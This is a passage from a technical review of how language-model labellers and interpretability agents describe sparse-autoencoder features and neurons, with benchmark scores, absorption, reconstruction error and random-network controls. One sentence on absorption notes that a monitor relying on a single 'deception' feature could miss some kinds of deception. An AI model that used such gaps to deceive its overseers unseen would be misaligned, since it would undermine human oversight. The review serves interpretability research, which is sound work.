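
f₂ = ReLU(x₂ − x₁)

f₃ = ReLU(2.5x₁ + 2.5x₂ − 2.5)

| Features present | Neurons 1 and 2 | SAE entries 1, 2 and 3 |
|---|---|---|
| 1 only | (1, 0) | (1, 0, 0) |
| 2 only | (0, 1) | (0, 1, 0) |
| 3 only | (0.7, 0.7) | (0, 0, 1) |
| 1 and 2 | (1, 1) | (0, 0, 2.5) |

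A label that mentions only feature 1 is incomplete for neuron 1 but correct for entry 1. The SAE still fails when features 1 and 2 occur together. The wrong answer even has a lower penalty, since it uses entry 3 at a strength of about 1.4 instead of entries 1 and 2 at 1 each. If the features are rare, though, this failure would seldom spoil a label.

Entry 1 has the direction (1, 0), but its encoder weights are (1, −1). Subtracting neuron 2's activation keeps entry 1 from activating on feature 3. Bricken and colleagues saw the same thing in trained SAEs, where the encoder weights of similar features tilt away from each other. Some SAEs use the same weights in the encoder and the decoder. In this example, such an SAE would need a bias of −0.7 to keep entry 1 from activating on feature 3, which would cut entry 1's activation on feature 1 from 1 to 0.3.

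### Searching for directions that are easy to explain

The first sign that other directions might get better labels than neurons did not involve an SAE. In their GPT-2 XL study, Bills and colleagues started with random directions in a layer's activation space and adjusted them to make them easier to explain. As Atkinson and Feucht describe the procedure, GPT-4 labels a direction, and a model predicts the direction's activations from the label. The search then holds these predictions fixed and shifts the direction slightly so that its real activations correlate better with them. GPT-4 then writes a new label, and the cycle repeats.

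In layer 10, the resulting directions had an average simulation score of 0.718, compared with 0.147 for the layer's neurons. The directions' average is higher than the scores of about 98.5% of the neurons. Both were labelled with the same method, so GPT-4's limitations cannot entirely explain the neurons' low scores.

But the search optimised the same score that the researchers used to judge it. It found directions that fit GPT-4's labels, but the network may not use those directions. A few well-explained directions also do not describe the whole layer, whereas an SAE is trained to reconstruct all of the layer's activations, without using any labels.

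### The first tests of SAE features

Cunningham, Ewart and colleagues (2023), in *Sparse Autoencoders Find Highly Interpretable Features in Language Models*, applied OpenAI's labelling method and top-and-random scoring to SAE features, but used GPT-3.5 instead of GPT-4 to predict the activations. Most of their tests were on the residual stream of Pythia-70M, which has no neurons. They compared 150 SAE features with the stream's own coordinates, random directions, and directions found by principal component analysis and independent component analysis (ICA). The SAE features scored much higher in the early layers, but were only about level with ICA in layer 4 and hardly better than the alternatives in the last layer. The labels were far from perfect even in the early layers, where the first five features in one dictionary scored 0.33, −0.11, 0.55, 0.57 and 0.19.

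One SAE feature responds mainly to apostrophes, and removing it makes the model less likely to predict an "s" next. Two other features respond to apostrophes in different contexts, such as "I'll" and "don't". A related coordinate of the residual stream also responds strongly to apostrophes, but apostrophes account for little of its weaker activity. A labeller who relied on its top-activating examples would therefore be misled.

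Cunningham and colleagues reported mixed success on MLP neurons. Many SAE features were easier to interpret than the neurons, but many others were "dead", meaning they never activated. In one dictionary with twice as many features as neurons, fewer than half were active enough to label, which left fewer features to label than there were neurons.

The gain in scores did not depend on a large dictionary, either. Dictionaries with fewer entries than the residual stream has dimensions scored about as well, although they reconstructed the activations less accurately. Better labels for SAE features therefore do not prove that a layer is in superposition, because they could also come from choosing better directions for features that would have fit without overlapping, as in the rotation example in the opening section.

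### Blind ratings and a control

Bricken and colleagues compared SAE features with the MLP neurons of their one-layer model. Their main dictionary had 4,096 entries for 512 neurons. One of the researchers, Adam Jermyn, rated 162 features and neurons without knowing which were which. He scored each out of 14, based on his confidence in an interpretation, how well the activating tokens and the unit's effects on the next token fitted it, and how specific it was.

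The median neuron scored 0, meaning Jermyn could not suggest what it represented, while the median SAE feature scored 12. The examples came from the full range of activations, so a neuron could not score well just because its strongest activations had something in common. But Jermyn, who helped write the paper, was the only rater, and the blinding may have been imperfect if features and neurons were easy to tell apart.

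The researchers also ran two automated tests. In one, Anthropic's model Claude read 49 examples for each unit, wrote an explanation, and used it to predict activations on 60 short passages. Its predictions were significantly better for SAE features than for neurons. In the other, Claude judged from the explanation whether a unit would make a particular token more likely to come next. It was right 74% of the time for SAE features and 58% for neurons (guessing would give 50%). The second result is useful evidence because the SAE is trained only on activations, without information about their effects on the output.

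One sparse-autoencoder feature responds mainly to Arabic script, which makes up 0.13% of the training tokens but 81% of the tokens that activate the feature and 98% of those that activate it strongly. Only one neuron in the layer had any Arabic in its top 20 examples, and that was a single example. The neuron whose activations best matched the feature's responded to a mixture of non-English languages. A labeller going through the neurons one at a time could not have found a clean Arabic unit, because the feature's direction combines at least 27 of them.

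A control experiment makes the automated scores harder to interpret. Bricken and colleagues shuffled the weights of the language model, which destroyed whatever it had learned, and trained another SAE on its activations. Claude's median score for predicting activations was higher for these features than for those from the trained model. Many of the shuffled model's features responded to a single token, such as "span" or "file", which made them very easy to label. A good label can therefore describe a pattern in the text that the model has not learned to use.

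The two models did differ on the other tests. Jermyn rated the trained model higher, and Claude could only guess how the shuffled model's features affected the next token. Among features that responded to more than one token, the trained model also had higher activation scores.

### The same labeller on both units

The most useful large comparison is by Paulo, Mallen and colleagues (2024), in *Automatically Interpreting Millions of Features in Large Language Models*. They used Llama 3.1 70B to label SAE features and neurons of the same models, and to judge the labels. They gave the labeller 40 short passages that activated the unit, with the active tokens marked. For the detection score, the judge had to distinguish 100 activating passages from 100 others. Ten of the activating passages came from each tenth of the activation range, so weak activations counted as much as strong ones.

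They also used "fuzzing", in which the judge sees passages with certain tokens marked and decides whether the marks fit the label. This tests whether a label identifies the right words as well as the right kind of passage. The table gives median scores.

| Unit | Detection | Fuzzing |
|---|---|---|
| Gemma 2 9B, SAE with 131,000 features | 0.74 | 0.76 |
| Gemma 2 9B, SAE with 16,000 features | 0.70 | 0.73 |
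| Gemma 2 9B, neurons | 0.59 | 0.62 |
| Llama 3.1 8B, SAE on MLP outputs | 0.79 | 0.79 |
| Llama 3.1 8B, SAE on the residual stream | 0.83 | 0.81 |
| Llama 3.1 8B, neurons | 0.53 | 0.55 |
| Labels that belong to other units or are otherwise random | 0.51 | 0.51 |

For the neurons in this table, Paulo and colleagues counted a neuron as active only when it was among the 32 most active on a token. This removes many weak activations, and it gave slightly higher scores than using the top 256. Even so, the labels for Llama's neurons were hardly better than random ones.

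The incomplete label "chess" also scored 0.53 in the three-meaning example. The labels for Llama's neurons may be similarly incomplete, but wrong labels would score about the same. The instructions also put mixed neurons at a disadvantage by requiring one short interpretation and ruling out lists. The comparison therefore shows that SAE features suit single-concept labels better than neurons do, but not how much of the difference would remain if the labeller could write "chess, road transport or cooking".

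SAE features still had some of the problems that affect neurons. Given only the top examples for one feature, the labeller described a buffer, something that separates or protects. Given examples from the whole range, it added buffs and the television character Buffy, and the detection score rose from 0.74 to 0.93. For another feature, the top examples produced a label about food that scored 0.89, while examples from the whole range produced a vague label about grammar that scored 0.54. Neither way of choosing examples was always better, even for units supposed to have a single meaning.

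### Later benchmarks

Label quality has since become a standard way to compare SAEs. *Does higher interpretability imply better utility?* (2025) describes how SAEBench, a widely used set of tests, measures it. A language model writes a description of an SAE feature, then predicts which new passages will activate the feature. The score is the share of correct predictions. Like any accuracy score, it is informative only if the set of passages is balanced.

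The choice of encoder can affect the labels considerably. *Compute Optimal Inference and Provable Amortisation Gap in Sparse Autoencoders* (2024) compared three ways of computing feature activations for the same layer of GPT-2. The median F1 score, which combines precision and recall, was about 0.6 for both an ordinary SAE and a classical sparse-coding algorithm, and 0.83 when the encoder was a multilayer network. An average score for "SAE features" therefore depends on the SAE's design as well as on the model.

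Neurons scored higher than SAE features in PRISM's tests, but the two came from different models. Paulo and colleagues provide better evidence because they compared neurons and features using the same model and labeller.

### SAGE tests its explanations

All the labellers so far in this section worked in one pass. *SAGE* (Han, Xu and colleagues, 2025) introduces an interpretability agent for SAE features that works in several steps. The agent starts from ten top-activating examples and forms four hypotheses about the feature. For each hypothesis, GPT-5 writes a test sentence, observes the feature's activation, and then accepts, rejects or revises the hypothesis or tries another sentence. The agent finally combines the accepted hypotheses into a description, which can include more than one meaning.

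The agent is also prompted to include at least one hypothesis about what should *not* activate the feature. In one example, the one-pass label covered "n't" contractions in general. SAGE tested "won't" and "don't", found no activation, and narrowed the description to "can't". The top examples alone could not have ruled out the other contractions as clearly.

Han and colleagues tested ten random features in each of four layers of three models. They compared their method with the one-pass method of Neuronpedia, a public library of SAE features, using the same starting examples and GPT-5 as the labeller. The Qwen3 4B features came from a transcoder, which is closely related to an SAE. The table shows the published scores averaged over the four layers.

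| Model | Generated sentences that activate the feature, one-pass | Generated sentences that activate the feature, SAGE | Correlation with real activations, one-pass | Correlation with real activations, SAGE |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-OSS 20B | 31% | 64% | 0.60 | 0.73 |
| Qwen3 4B | 17% | 40% | 0.66 | 0.68 |
| Gemma 2 2B | 42% | 72% | 0.67 | 0.74 |

For the first measure, a language model wrote sentences that fitted the description, and a sentence counted as a success if it produced at least half the highest activation among the starting examples. SAGE roughly doubled the success rate. SAGE also writes such sentences as part of its own procedure, so a large gain is not surprising.

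The correlation is a better test of whether a description is complete, because it uses existing passages with high, medium and low activations. The average gain in correlation was only 0.07. With ten features per layer, some differences between layers are probably noise, but SAGE never did worse than the one-pass method.

Some features needed more than one explanation. SAGE described one as responding to "amnesty" and also to "Darmstadt", "hamstring" and "Armstrong", words that share some letters but have little meaning in common. A feature for the word "terrestrial" also responded weakly to "aquatic" when the two appeared in the same list. Han and colleagues say many SAE features respond to several distinct patterns, but they don't report how many of their own features did.

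### An agent that also finds the features

An SAE can have hundreds of thousands of features, so a researcher interested in Spanish text or harmful requests first has to find the relevant ones. *Automated Interpretability and Feature Discovery in Language Models with Agents* (Marin-Llobet and Ferrando, 2026) presents InterpAgent, which uses one agent to find features and another to explain them.

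The first agent compares activations across groups of prompts, such as prompts in different languages, and looks for features that are much more active in one group. A language model then discards candidates that seem irrelevant. For Arabic and Hebrew, the comparison produced 3,394 candidates, and the language model kept six. The features it kept were significantly more active on the intended prompts than on random ones.

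The second agent writes sentences that should activate a feature and similar ones that should not, measures the results, and revises its explanation up to four times. It ranks all the explanations on seven metrics, including detection and fuzzing. Marin-Llobet and Ferrando report how often a revised explanation ranked above the original one-pass label.

| Model that writes the explanations | Features | Revised explanation wins | One-pass label wins |
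|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o mini | 1,600 | 63.5% | 36.6% |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 300 | 79.2% | 20.8% |
| Claude 4 Sonnet | 60 | 83.3% | 16.7% |

In these comparisons, the one-pass label competed against as many as four revisions. If all five explanations were equally good, it would win 20% of the time. Gemini's one-pass labels won almost exactly that often, Claude's slightly less often, and GPT-4o mini's more often. The figures support keeping several candidates and choosing the best, but they are not evidence that a typical revision improves on the original.

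Individual examples are more convincing. The one-pass label for one feature referred to knowledge of technology and troubleshooting, while the revised explanations correctly described the feature as responding to informal French. The system also reports that a feature has several meanings when two distinct explanations both score well and neither is better on every measure, as it did for a feature with competing explanations about computer code and scientific terms. Marin-Llobet and Ferrando don't report how often this happened.

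### A cleaner unit or a better explainer?

An agent's description of an SAE feature can be better than a one-pass label for a neuron because the feature is less polysemantic, because the agent is a better explainer, or both. Most of the studies above changed only the type of unit or only the explanation method, so they can partly separate these effects.

| Study | What changed | Measure | Before | After |
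|---|---|---|---|---|
| Bills and colleagues | Neurons to optimised directions | Simulation score | 0.15 | 0.72 |
| Bricken and colleagues | Neurons to SAE features | Predicting effects on the next token | 58% | 74% |
| Paulo and colleagues, Llama | Neurons to SAE features of MLP outputs | Detection | 0.53 | 0.79 |
| Paulo and colleagues, Gemma | Llama 8B to Claude 3.5 Sonnet as labeller | Detection | 0.70 | 0.75 |
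| Han and colleagues | One-pass labels to an agent | Correlation | 0.64 | 0.71 |
| Han and colleagues | One-pass labels to an agent | Generated sentences that activate the feature | 30% | 59% |

In Paulo and colleagues' experiments, labelling SAE features instead of neurons raised detection scores by 0.26 in Llama, and by 0.15 in Gemma with the larger SAE. Replacing a small labeller with a much stronger one raised them by only 0.05. Labels written by people scored 0.74, no better than those by Llama 70B. For one-pass labels, the choice between neurons and SAE features seems to matter much more than the choice of labeller.

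This may not hold for agents. SAGE's gain in generated sentences is large, but its size on neurons is unknown. An agent might help more on neurons, because a mixed neuron has more meanings to find through experiments, or less, because the agent would stop after finding the first few. OpenAI improved its scores on neurons by having GPT-4 revise its labels, but did not try this on SAE features.

None of these studies runs the same interpretability agent on both the neurons and the SAE features of one model. Marin-Llobet and Ferrando come closest, testing SAE features in Gemma 2 and 14 neurons in a small model trained on Python code. The explanations of these neurons predicted activations with an average accuracy of 75%. But most of the small model's weights are zero, a design that tends to produce clean neurons. The result shows that the system can work without an SAE, but it is weak evidence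 about ordinary neurons in Gemma.

The missing experiment would be fairly simple. Researchers could choose one layer of a model with a public SAE, draw 100 neurons and 100 SAE features at random, and have a one-pass labeller and an agent label each one, using the same number of model calls. Both methods should be allowed to name several concepts per label. Testing the labels on passages from the full activation range would show how much the type of unit and the labelling method each affect label quality, and whether any advantage from the agent differs between neurons and features.

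### How close do SAE features come to planted functions?

The best argument for using SAE features is that they resemble the simplest planted functions in the ways that matter most to an agent. FIND's imitation neurons are close to zero on unrelated words and never negative. SAE features are never negative either, and they are usually zero: Bricken and colleagues found that 88% of SAE feature activations on random text were exactly zero, compared with 54% for neurons. A clear response to a test sentence is therefore more informative from a feature than from a neuron.

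An SAE can also undo some of the mixing of concepts that planted functions leave out. An SAE feature can combine several neurons, such as the three whose sum picked out "social security" in Gurnee and colleagues' study, so an agent has to find only one concept. FIND's 140 single-concept functions are then a much more relevant test, and an agent's weakness on "A or B" functions matters less.

SAE features offer a partial substitute for a known answer. When Bricken and colleagues fixed the Arabic feature at its highest observed activation, the model started producing Arabic text. The label came from the inputs that activate the feature, so the feature's effect on the output was an independent check of the label.

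We can roughly compare FIND's results with Paulo and colleagues' by putting both on a scale from 0% for guessing to 100% for a perfect score. On this scale, GPT-4's descriptions in FIND scored 84% when it had ten example words. Paulo and colleagues' median detection scores correspond to 48% for Gemma's larger SAE and 58% for the SAE on Llama's MLP outputs, but only 18% and 6% for the two models' neurons. The tests and labellers differ, so the exact percentages mean little, but SAE features score well below planted functions, and neurons score much lower still.

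Context accounts for part of the remaining gap. Bricken and colleagues found over a hundred features in one dictionary that respond mainly to the word "the", each in a different kind of text. Recognising road transport from single words does not show that an agent can tell "the" in physics from "the" in mathematics.

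## What do labels of sparse-autoencoder features still miss?

A single-concept function in FIND responds to most words that fit its concept and to almost nothing else. But an SAE feature whose label fits all its top-activating examples may still fail to respond to part of the labeled concept, or may affect the model's output in ways the label doesn't suggest. Even a perfect label for every feature would leave some of the layer's activity unexplained.

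### Missing half the concept

Suppose an SAE feature activates on 100 of the 200 chess passages in a collection of a million passages, and on nothing else. Every activating passage fits the label "chess", so reading more of them wouldn't reveal a problem. A detection test probably wouldn't either. If researchers draw 100 non-activating passages at random, there is only about a 1% chance that any of them is about chess, so a judge who applies the label carefully will almost always get a perfect score. The correlation between the label and the feature's activation over all passages is more informative, at 0.71.

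The label "chess" covers many inputs that don't activate this feature, whereas for the three-meaning neuron it covered too few of the activating inputs.

Tian, Tian and Hu (2025) tested how common this is in *Measuring Sparse Autoencoder Feature Sensitivity*. They define a feature's sensitivity as the probability that it activates on texts similar to its activating examples. For each feature, they collected 15 short examples, ten of them with the highest activations. GPT-4.1 mini read these, with the activating words marked, and wrote ten new texts with the same traits. The feature's sensitivity score was the share of new texts that activated it.

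The procedure omits labels by design, because if a text written from a label fails to activate a feature, either the label or the feature could be the cause. In early trials, adding a label made the new texts less likely to work, apparently because some labels were too general. This may partly explain why so many sentences written from one-pass labels failed in the SAGE study.

The main results come from Gemma Scope, a public collection of SAEs for Google's Gemma 2 models. In one layer of Gemma 2 2B, average sensitivity was 0.92 to 0.94 for dictionaries of 65,000 features and 0.85 to 0.87 for dictionaries of a million. Sensitivity also fell with dictionary size in seven other groups of smaller SAEs, each with a different design.

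These averages probably make the larger dictionaries look better than they are. Tian and colleagues excluded features with fewer than 15 examples in two million tokens, and features that often stayed inactive on shortened versions of their own examples. This removed 51% of the features they sampled from the smaller dictionaries and 79% from the largest. The remaining features are more common and depend less on long contexts, so they are the most likely to score well.

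A feature with a good label can still have low sensitivity. In one dictionary of a million features, 1,347 of the tested features had a labelling score of at least 0.9. Of these, 82 activated on at most half of the new texts, and 23 on at most a fifth. Human raters compared 62 of the texts that did not activate the feature with real examples and judged 79% of them indistinguishable, compared with 83% of texts that did activate it. The raters, who included one of the researchers, did not know which texts had activated the feature.

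That check rules out careless writing by GPT-4.1 mini as the main cause, but the feature may still track a narrower property that neither the raters nor the model identified. In that case, the feature works reliably and the obvious label is too broad.

### Why "starts with S" becomes false

Some gaps in a feature's coverage have a known cause. In *A is for Absorption*, Chanin, Wilken-Smith and colleagues (2024) studied features that respond to a word's first letter, which are convenient to test because the correct letter is known for every word.

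Larger dictionaries often divide a concept among several features, an effect called feature splitting. A feature for mathematics may split into features for algebra and geometry. In one Gemma Scope SAE, Chanin and colleagues found separate features for words that start with a lower-case "l" and words that start with a capital "L". An agent can label both correctly, but someone looking for a single "starts with L" feature will have to combine them.

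Absorption is more troublesome. Another Gemma Scope SAE has a feature that activates on most words that start with "s", but not on "short". A separate feature for "short" activates instead and also represents the word's first letter.

The sparsity penalty encourages this. Suppose the model represents "starts with S" and the word "short" as perpendicular directions of length 1. The activation for "snake" contains only the first direction, while the activation for "short" contains both. An SAE can rebuild these activations perfectly in two ways.

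| Word | Separate features | Penalty | With absorption | Penalty |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| "snake" | "S" at 1 | 1 | "S" at 1 | 1 |
| "short" | "S" at 1 and "short" at 1 | 2 | "short" at 1.41 | 1.41 |

With absorption, the "short" feature points halfway between the original directions for "short" and "starts with 's'", so one feature can represent both at a lower penalty than two. The reconstruction is just as accurate, because "short" always starts with "s" and the SAE never has to represent the word without its first letter. Some SAEs limit the number of active features instead of applying a penalty, and in those, absorption allows another feature to be active.

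Chanin and colleagues reproduced the effect in a toy SAE with four known features. When the features occurred independently, the SAE recovered all four. When a specific feature could occur only together with a general one, the general feature stopped activating whenever the specific one was present.

The researchers also checked that the real "short" feature carries information about the first letter. Its direction overlaps only slightly with the "starts with S" direction, about a fifth as much as the main "S" feature's does, but it activates about five times as strongly, so the two features contribute similar amounts along that direction. When the researchers asked the model for the first letter of "short", switching off the "short" feature had by far the largest effect on the answer. After they removed the "S" component from the feature's direction, switching it off had no significant effect.

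The obvious label therefore leaves something out for both features. "Starts with S" should be "starts with S, except 'short' and any other word that has its own feature". These exceptions depend on which other features the dictionary contains, so they may change in a larger one. The label "short" correctly describes what activates the other feature but omits part of what that feature does.

An interpretability agent would have trouble finding such exceptions. If 2% of the words that start with "s" were exceptions, an agent that tried 20 "s" words at random would miss every exception about two-thirds of the time. GPT-4 usually overlooked even the planted exceptions in FIND's fact functions, which covered a whole region. The exceptions to a real absorbed feature are harder to find because they need not have anything in common.

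Chanin and colleagues found absorption in every SAE they tested, including hundreds of public ones, and found it more often in larger and sparser SAEs. They counted a case only when none of the main features for a letter activated and one other feature clearly took their place, so they probably missed milder cases. They reported the rates in charts rather than as exact figures.

The same thing can happen with any general concept that has common special cases, not just first letters. A monitor that relied on one "deception" feature might miss a particular kind of deception that has its own feature. The miss would be harder to detect because deception has no test as simple as checking a word's spelling.

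### What activates a feature and what it does

A label based on activating inputs also leaves out the feature's effect on the output. Liu, Li and colleagues (2026), in *From Input to Output*, built an interpretability agent called DAFI (Dual-End Agentic Feature Interpretation) to describe both. For each feature, it writes one hypothesis each about what activates the feature, which words the feature makes more likely, and how the two are connected.

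To test the input hypothesis, a language model writes sentences that should activate the feature and closely related ones that should not. To test the output hypothesis, DAFI changes the feature's activation in a suitable text and records which next tokens become more or less likely. The hypothesis's score rises if it covers the promoted tokens and falls if it covers suppressed ones. A judge rates the proposed connection from 1 to 5. If a hypothesis fails, the agent revises it or collects more evidence, for up to ten rounds.

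DAFI can also search for activating words more thoroughly than the agents described earlier. It can insert nearly all of Gemma 2 2B's roughly 256,000 vocabulary tokens into a short template and record the activations. For one feature, no token caused activation on its own, but 39 did after the word "Despite", including "soundness" and "flawless". A full scan can find triggers that are hard to guess, but only in the contexts chosen for the scan.

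On 100 features, DAFI's input descriptions scored 91.4%, compared with 78.3% for SAGE, and DAFI used slightly fewer tokens per feature. The score is the harmonic mean of the share of matching sentences that activate the feature and the share of related sentences that do not. DAFI's descriptions scored 82.1% before any revision, so most of its lead came from the revisions. But DAFI revises its hypotheses to raise this same score and keeps its best attempt, which gives it an advantage over an agent with a different goal.

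The score, like other tests built on generated sentences, will rarely detect a meaning that the hypothesis omits. In one case from Liu and colleagues, the public activating examples for a feature in layer 18 were mostly the English word "the". The vocabulary scan found related words in other languages, such as the Italian "nella" ("in the"), and the hypothesis "Italian prepositional articles" earned a perfect score even though it leaves out "the".

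In the study, the input and output descriptions both passed for 215 of the 250 features. For 70.7% of those 215, the two descriptions had different meanings.

| Relation between input and output | Share of features | Example of what activates the feature | Example of what it promotes |
|---|---|---|---|
| Equivalent: the same core concept | 29.3% | Construction materials | "mortar", "limestone", "blocks" |
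| Shift: different concepts with a clear connection | 63.7% | Tourism | "Malibu", "Kauai", "Puglia" |
| Break: no established connection | 7.0% | "progress" and related forms | British forms such as "whilst" and "enquiry" |

The 70.7% depends on a fuzzy boundary between equivalents and shifts. Construction materials and "mortar" count as equivalent, while trucks and "freight" count as a shift. A language model helped classify the features, and when two researchers independently labelled a sample of 40, they agreed on only 70%. Many shifts are also to be expected from a network that predicts the next word, since a text about tourism is likely to mention a destination soon. The 7% with no clear connection are more worrying, because nobody could work out the effect from the input label.

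Even when a feature's effect is closely related to its label, the effect can be hard to predict from the label. Anthropic's *Circuits Updates* (2026) describes two features that both activate on "green" and have similar top examples. They come from a cross-layer transcoder, a relative of the SAE that imitates MLP blocks across several layers. When the researchers asked the model for the colour of grass, suppressing one feature changed the answer from green to red, while suppressing the other did nothing. The second feature mattered for colour codes in programming, where suppressing it changed the model's answer from the code for green to the code for blue.

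The researchers then gave the language model Opus 4.7 ten groups of similar-looking features and asked which feature in each group would change the answer to a certain prompt. On a scale where 0 means always ranking the right feature first and 0.5 is what guessing would give, Opus scored 0.457 from the top-activating examples alone, only slightly better than guessing. Adding the words each feature promotes and the later features it influences improved the score to 0.355. Anthropic chose the groups to be confusing and there were only ten, so the result is weak evidence about typical features.

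### What the dictionary leaves out

An SAE rebuilds a layer's activations only approximately, and no feature label covers the difference, which is called the reconstruction error. Researchers usually report the explained variance, which is 1 for a perfect reconstruction and 0 for an SAE that always outputs the average activations.

In *Sanity Checks for Sparse Autoencoders*, Korznikov, Galichin and colleagues (2026) trained SAEs with 73,728 features on a middle layer of Gemma 2 2B. One common type of SAE explained 85% of the variance with about 160 features active on each token. Any description built only from its features would miss the other 15%, however good the labels were.

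Larger dictionaries reduce the error, but perhaps not to zero. *Decomposing The Dark Matter of Sparse Autoencoders* (Engels, Smith and Tegmark, 2024) divides the error into a part that a linear function of the original activations can predict and a "nonlinear" part that it cannot. The predictable part probably includes features that the SAE has not yet learned. In the middle layers of two Gemma models, the nonlinear part stayed roughly constant as the dictionary grew, provided the number of active features stayed the same. Larger SAEs also tended to do badly on the same tokens as smaller ones.

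If this trend continues at larger sizes, adding features will never remove the nonlinear part of the error. When Engels and colleagues inserted each kind of error into the model, both kinds made its predictions worse, roughly in proportion to the size of the error. A new SAE trained on the nonlinear error also produced features that were harder to interpret.

Training SAEs on a narrower range of text helps somewhat. *Resurrecting the Salmon* (2025) reports that SAEs trained only on clinical text left a smaller error on such text than the general Gemma Scope SAEs. A larger share of the remaining error was nonlinear, so specialisation seems to recover missing features without solving the harder problem of nonlinear error.

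A complete set of labels would still not show how the model computes a layer's activations or what later layers do with them, because an SAE for one layer describes only the activations themselves. To explain an answer, researchers also need the connections between features, as with the two "green" features.

SAEs trained on the same layer can also find different features. Gerasimov, Rusalev and colleagues (2026), in *Unstable Features, Reproducible Subspaces*, trained 96 SAEs on the same layer of GPT-2, changing only the random seed. They counted a feature as reappearing if another SAE had a feature with a similar direction. About 45% of features reappeared in nearly every run, while 8% reappeared in almost none. In a middle layer of Gemma 2 2B, with a dictionary of the same size, only about 1% reappeared in almost none.

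The word "substring" appeared in 39% of the labels for unstable features, such as one for words that start with "Tor", but in only 11% of those for stable features. Removing unstable features also damaged the reconstruction and the model's predictions much less than removing stable ones. As a group, however, the unstable features' directions occupied a similar part of activation space in every run. The SAEs seem to find the same region but divide it differently, so an accurate label for an unstable feature may describe an arbitrary piece of a real structure.

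### Good scores from untrained networks

A high labelling score does not show that the model has learned what the label describes. Bricken and colleagues saw a sign of this when features from their shuffled one-layer model received high scores. Heap, Lawson and colleagues (2025) tested for the same problem in much larger models in *Automated Interpretability Metrics Do Not Distinguish Trained and Random Transformers*.

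Researchers trained SAEs on Pythia models with 70 million to 6.9 billion parameters, and on copies of the same models with random weights. Llama 3.1 70B labelled 100 features from each SAE and then judged whether marked words fitted the labels. The scores for the trained and random versions overlapped in the largest model, but the random versions scored lower in the smallest.

This seems to happen because a transformer turns each token into a list of numbers, and a given token always gets the same list, even if the numbers are random. Later layers with random weights change this list but don't erase all trace of the token. An SAE can therefore find a direction for "papers", and a labeller can correctly describe the feature as responding to that word. When Heap and colleagues gave every token a new random list each time it appeared, labelling scores fell almost to chance.

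Heap and colleagues did find differences between SAE features in trained and random models. In the trained models, features in later layers responded to a wider variety of tokens, while those in the random models mostly responded to one or a few. Only the trained models had features that responded to many different tokens and still matched their labels well. This difference was not visible in the average score. Heap and colleagues also mention earlier work on chess, in which SAEs found much more meaningful structure in trained models than in random ones.

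In a later control, Gerasimov and colleagues again found high labelling scores for features from a GPT-2 with random weights, but these features did not reappear when they trained the SAE with a different seed. Checking whether a feature reappears could therefore serve as a second test, although it would not show what the feature does.

*The Signs Were Always There* (2026) ran a control on the models' own dimensions instead of SAE features. Its search for recognisable features scored 0.76 to 0.84 on three trained models and 0.60 to 0.68 on untrained versions, where 0.5 is chance. The untrained versions produced no coherent features. The method differs too much for a direct comparison, but labelling does not always give good results on random networks. An SAE may make good results easier to get because it can devote thousands of features to individual tokens.

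Korznikov and colleagues instead used a trained language model and made part of the SAE random. In one version, each feature's decoder direction had to stay close to a random starting direction. The labels for this version scored about 0.87, compared with 0.90 for a normal SAE. They conclude that good scores on current metrics do not guarantee that an SAE has found meaningful features.

That version was still partly trained. Its limit, a cosine similarity of 0.8, allows training to determine 36% of a direction's squared length, and its encoder, which controls when each feature activates, was free to learn. A label describes when a feature activates, so a random encoder is the fairer control. When the researchers froze the encoder at random values, only about 30% of the features scored above 0.7. The labelling score can therefore detect a badly damaged SAE, but it distinguishes poorly between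 a good one and a mediocre one.

Given these results, Paulo and colleagues' scores still show that short labels fit SAE features better than they fit neurons, but not that the features are the units the model itself uses. Tests of a feature's effects are better evidence on whether they are, and those tests did distinguish Bricken and colleagues' trained model from the shuffled one.

### Old faults and new ones

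Some of these faults would remain if researchers labelled neurons instead, while others exist only because the SAE is a second network with its own training objective.

| Fault | Does it also affect neurons? | What is different about SAEs |
|---|---|---|
| The unit misses part of its concept | Yes. A "days of the week" neuron ignored "Thursday" | Sensitivity falls as the dictionary grows |
| A concept splits into narrower ones | Partly. Several neurons can share a concept | The researchers' choice of dictionary size affects the number of pieces |
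| A specific unit absorbs cases from a general one | Not through this mechanism | The pressure for sparsity rewards it |
| The effect differs from the input label | Yes. A neuron for full stops could have several functions | Nothing fundamental |
| Part of the activity has no label | No. The neurons' activations are the layer's activations | Every imperfect reconstruction has this gap |
| The units depend on the random seed | Not within a trained model, whose neurons are fixed | A new SAE can divide the same layer differently |
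| The label scores well without showing anything learned | Yes, in principle, because the score only compares labels with activations | Features for single tokens make high scores easy |

A better agent could address the faults that feature labels share with neuron labels. It could test more examples of a concept, including ones a language model writes from real texts that activate the feature, and measure the feature's effect before choosing a label.

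Better labelling can't repair faults that come from the SAE. An agent that discovered every exception to "starts with S" could describe the feature accurately, but perhaps not briefly. It might do better to label a group of features together, for example the main "S" feature and those that have absorbed some of its words. The label would then be closer to the concept, but the agent would have to describe several units at once, a problem SAEs were supposed to avoid.

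## Can superposition be built into a test with known answers?

When an SAE feature doesn't activate on half of the chess passages in a collection, nobody can check whether the SAE missed a better chess feature in the model, because the model's true features are unknown. Planted units avoid this problem, but those in FIND and MAIA have at most two concepts each and share nothing with other units, so a fairer test would plant superposition too.

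Such a test needs more known features than neurons, so that neurons have to represent several features each. Some features should be much weaker or rarer than others, because top-activating examples tend to leave those out. The features should respond to ordinary text or images and have names, or a labeller would have nothing to describe. The score should show which meanings a description recovered and which it missed. Researchers have built several systems that meet some of these requirements, but none that meets them all.

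### Programs turned into networks

*Tracr* (Lindner, Kramár and colleagues, 2023) is a compiler that turns a short program into the weights of a working transformer. One program computes, at each position in a text, the fraction of tokens so far that are "x". Tracr turns the check for whether a token is "x" into an MLP block and the averaging step into an attention head. Each variable gets its own dimensions in the residual stream, so researchers know what every dimension means.

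This arrangement rules out superposition, so Lindner and colleagues added a compression step that forces it. A learned matrix compresses the residual stream into fewer dimensions whenever a block writes to it, and its transpose expands the stream again whenever a block reads from it. Training changes only this matrix, to make the compressed model reproduce the original model's outputs and its activations at every layer.

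The fraction program uses 14 dimensions and works about as well with six. In a version with eight, the most important variables mostly kept their own dimensions, while tokens the program never needs disappeared. The variables for position in the text, only one of which is active at a time, had overlapping directions. Important and sparse features behaved in much the same way in Elhage and colleagues' toy models.

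For a program that sorts numbers, however, compression changed the correct explanation of how the model works. The compressed model sorted almost perfectly, but its activations had a cosine similarity of only about 0.8 with the original's. The original has a separate dimension for each position a number can move to, while the compressed model seems to store the position as a single number. A grader who compared explanations with the original program would have marked a correct description of the compressed model as wrong.

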